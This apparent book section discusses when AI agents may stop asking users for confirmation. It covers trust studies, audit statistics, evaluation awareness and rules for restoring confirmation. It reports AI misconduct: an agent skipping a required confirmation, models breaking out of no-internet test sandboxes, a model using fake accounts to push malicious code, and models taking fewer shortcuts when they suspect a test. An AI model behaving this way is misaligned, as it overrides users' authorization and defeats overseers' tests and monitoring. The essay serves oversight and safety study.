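An agent with a good record might conclude that it no longer needs to ask. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) tested how people react when an agent stops asking. Its 30 participants read logs of a simulated week with an agent and rated their trust in it out of 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get her confirmation before it adds any review session to her calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session in a free slot without asking and then tells her.

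Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent stopped following the user's wishes about asking for confirmation, and rose by only 1.27 points when it followed them again, even though its work was correct throughout. In the logs where the agent complied, failed to comply and then complied again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate.

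The departures included both needless and missing questions. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking after the user had told it not to, but people forgave needless questions more easily than missing ones. In 68.3% of comparisons where the user had required approval, participants chose an agent that asked but did slightly incomplete work over one that did perfect work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, 85% chose an agent that asked unnecessarily but did perfect work over one that did incomplete work without asking.

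The participants read about someone else's imaginary week, so the study can't show how trust recovers over months of real use. It does suggest that skipping a required question does harm that the loss L omits, even when the agent guesses right. After a dozen good hotel bookings, the assistant can ask, "Shall I book refundable rooms under €150 a night without checking with you?" If the traveller agrees, she has changed what she authorizes, but the assistant oversteps if it stops checking without her agreement.

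### When a clean record stops applying

The 3/n limit holds only for cases like those in the audit. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small practice inbox before it deleted emails from her real one. Similarly, an assistant's 1,200 error-free bookings for solo travellers are little evidence of how well it would book for a family, where one child's expired passport can spoil the whole trip.

A good record may also not hold for a new model version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. A developer who updates the model every two months may never finish a 1,200-case audit of one version. It would help to run each new version on stored cases first and compare its proposals with what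 users turned out to want. This can reveal worse judgment about fares, but not behaviour that appears only when the agent has working tools.

Most developers cannot collect enough cases to justify relaxing the requirement for actions that risk rare, severe losses. If the loss would be $200,000 and asking the user costs $1, the formula requires 600,000 clean cases. The agent should keep asking for confirmation before such actions, or not take them.

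Auditors can miss rare events too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so four in 481 million is not an error rate. A developer can allow for imperfect auditors of ordinary purchases in the same way as for imperfect reviewers. If auditors find 90% of errors, the $400 ticket needs about 1,330 clean cases instead of 1,200.

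### Agents that suspect a test

A clean record is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave if the agent behaved well because it thought it was being tested. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

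A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's guidelines for Claude encourage this. But in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked the suspicion of a test to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

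In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The experiment tested only one added line in an artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its rate of shortcuts almost fivefold.

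Specialists can disagree about what an improvement in tests means. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

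A developer can avoid much of this problem by auditing ordinary use and choosing the cases at random after the agent has acted. The agent then can't tell which purchases someone will check. An agent that behaves well on $400 tickets while waiting for a bigger opportunity would still pass, so a clean record should count only for actions of about the same size.

### Low risk because of limited ability

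An agent's good record may also reflect what it can't yet do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

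An assistant that has never misled its user may have no wish to, or it may be unable to write a misleading confirmation request that the user would believe. A more capable model could gain that ability just as users start to delegate more. The developer should therefore record any inability that the decision to relax confirmation relies on, and test for it again in each new version.

Limits of this kind can be crossed before anyone is sure they have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

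Users who now watch and interrupt the agent instead of approving its actions have a related problem, because they need to be able to see what it is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make this possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

### The case against keeping old limits

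If developers waited until every doubt was gone, they would waste abilities that agents have already shown. Claude Code's 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more independence than people were giving them, a gap it calls "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

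This is good evidence that users can step in less often on coding tasks, where they can usually inspect and reverse the result. It is weaker evidence about permission, because an agent can finish a long task and still exceed its authorization. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but with a 50% success rate. Newer models do much better, but 50% is far below the 99.75% needed for the $400 ticket.

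Agents can also fail to act after users have delegated. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and harness with simulated users. In tasks where the user wanted the agent to act without asking, agents made no valid attempt at the action in 77% of runs. For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 46%. A developer who relaxes a confirmation requirement should therefore check that the agent starts acting, or users will bear the risk of delegation without saving any time.

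The strongest reason to relax most limits soon is that few actions need them. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share held elsewhere, a developer could require confirmation for every irreversible action and the agent would ask about only 8 actions in 1,000. About half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share would probably be higher for an assistant that buys tickets and sends emails. Even then, most of what the limits prevent an agent from doing alone is work that the user can undo, and relaxing the requirement for that work takes the least evidence.

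Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other aims when they conflict. This priority applies during the current phase of AI development, because today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Given that reason, it should weaken as people get better at checking what a model values. Until then, a confirmation requirement can still be relaxed if people make the decision. For example, a traveller exercises oversight when she tells her assistant to stop asking about refundable hotels, but the assistant would weaken that oversight if it stopped asking because it had decided by itself that it had earned her trust.

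### When to restore confirmation

Before relaxing the confirmation requirement, a developer should decide what would bring it back. AISI did something similar after the incident with the fake accounts. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor each evaluation as it ran, and reassess how it designs the tests. By 1 October it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Because AISI had named the conditions in advance, it could not easily lower them under pressure to resume.

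The table applies the same idea to agents that act for users.

| Event | What to restore | When to relax again |
|---|---|---|
| An audit or complaint confirms an unwanted action | Confirmation for that kind of action | After a new audit that starts once the developer has fixed the cause |
| The developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Confirmation for costly or irreversible actions | After the new version passes on stored cases, then on real ones |
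| The agent moves to a new setting, such as a much larger inbox | Confirmation for anything the user can't undo there | After an audit in that setting |
| The user has a new job, a new baby or another big change | Questions about preferences the change could affect | Once she has stated her new preferences |
| A purchase is larger than any in the audit | Confirmation for that purchase | After an audit that includes such amounts |
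| A service shortens the time for cancelling or restoring | Confirmation for the actions it affects | When users can again undo them in time |
| Someone may have hijacked the agent | Confirmation for everything, with its access suspended | Once the developer has found and closed the way in |
| Users start reversing more of the agent's actions | Confirmation for those actions | When an audit has explained the increase |
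| The agent behaves differently when told of a test | Confirmation for anything relaxed because of test results | After an audit of ordinary use |
| Auditing stops | Confirmation for anything that relied on it | When auditors have caught up |

Auditors will detect some of these events only if they keep checking after the prompts are removed. Suppose an update raises the share of unwanted tickets to 5%, and auditors check one purchase in ten. On average, they find the first unwanted ticket after 200 purchases, when the agent has bought about ten unwanted tickets. If they check every second purchase, they find it after about 40 purchases, when the agent has bought about two. Auditors should therefore check the largest share of purchases just after a change, and reduce that share as they find more purchases without problems.

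The developer's software should restore confirmation automatically, because an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor judge of whether it needs more supervision. Except after a hijacking, the software should restore only the prompts relevant to the event. If one wrong hotel booking brought back questions about every calendar entry, the traveller would soon approve them all without reading them.
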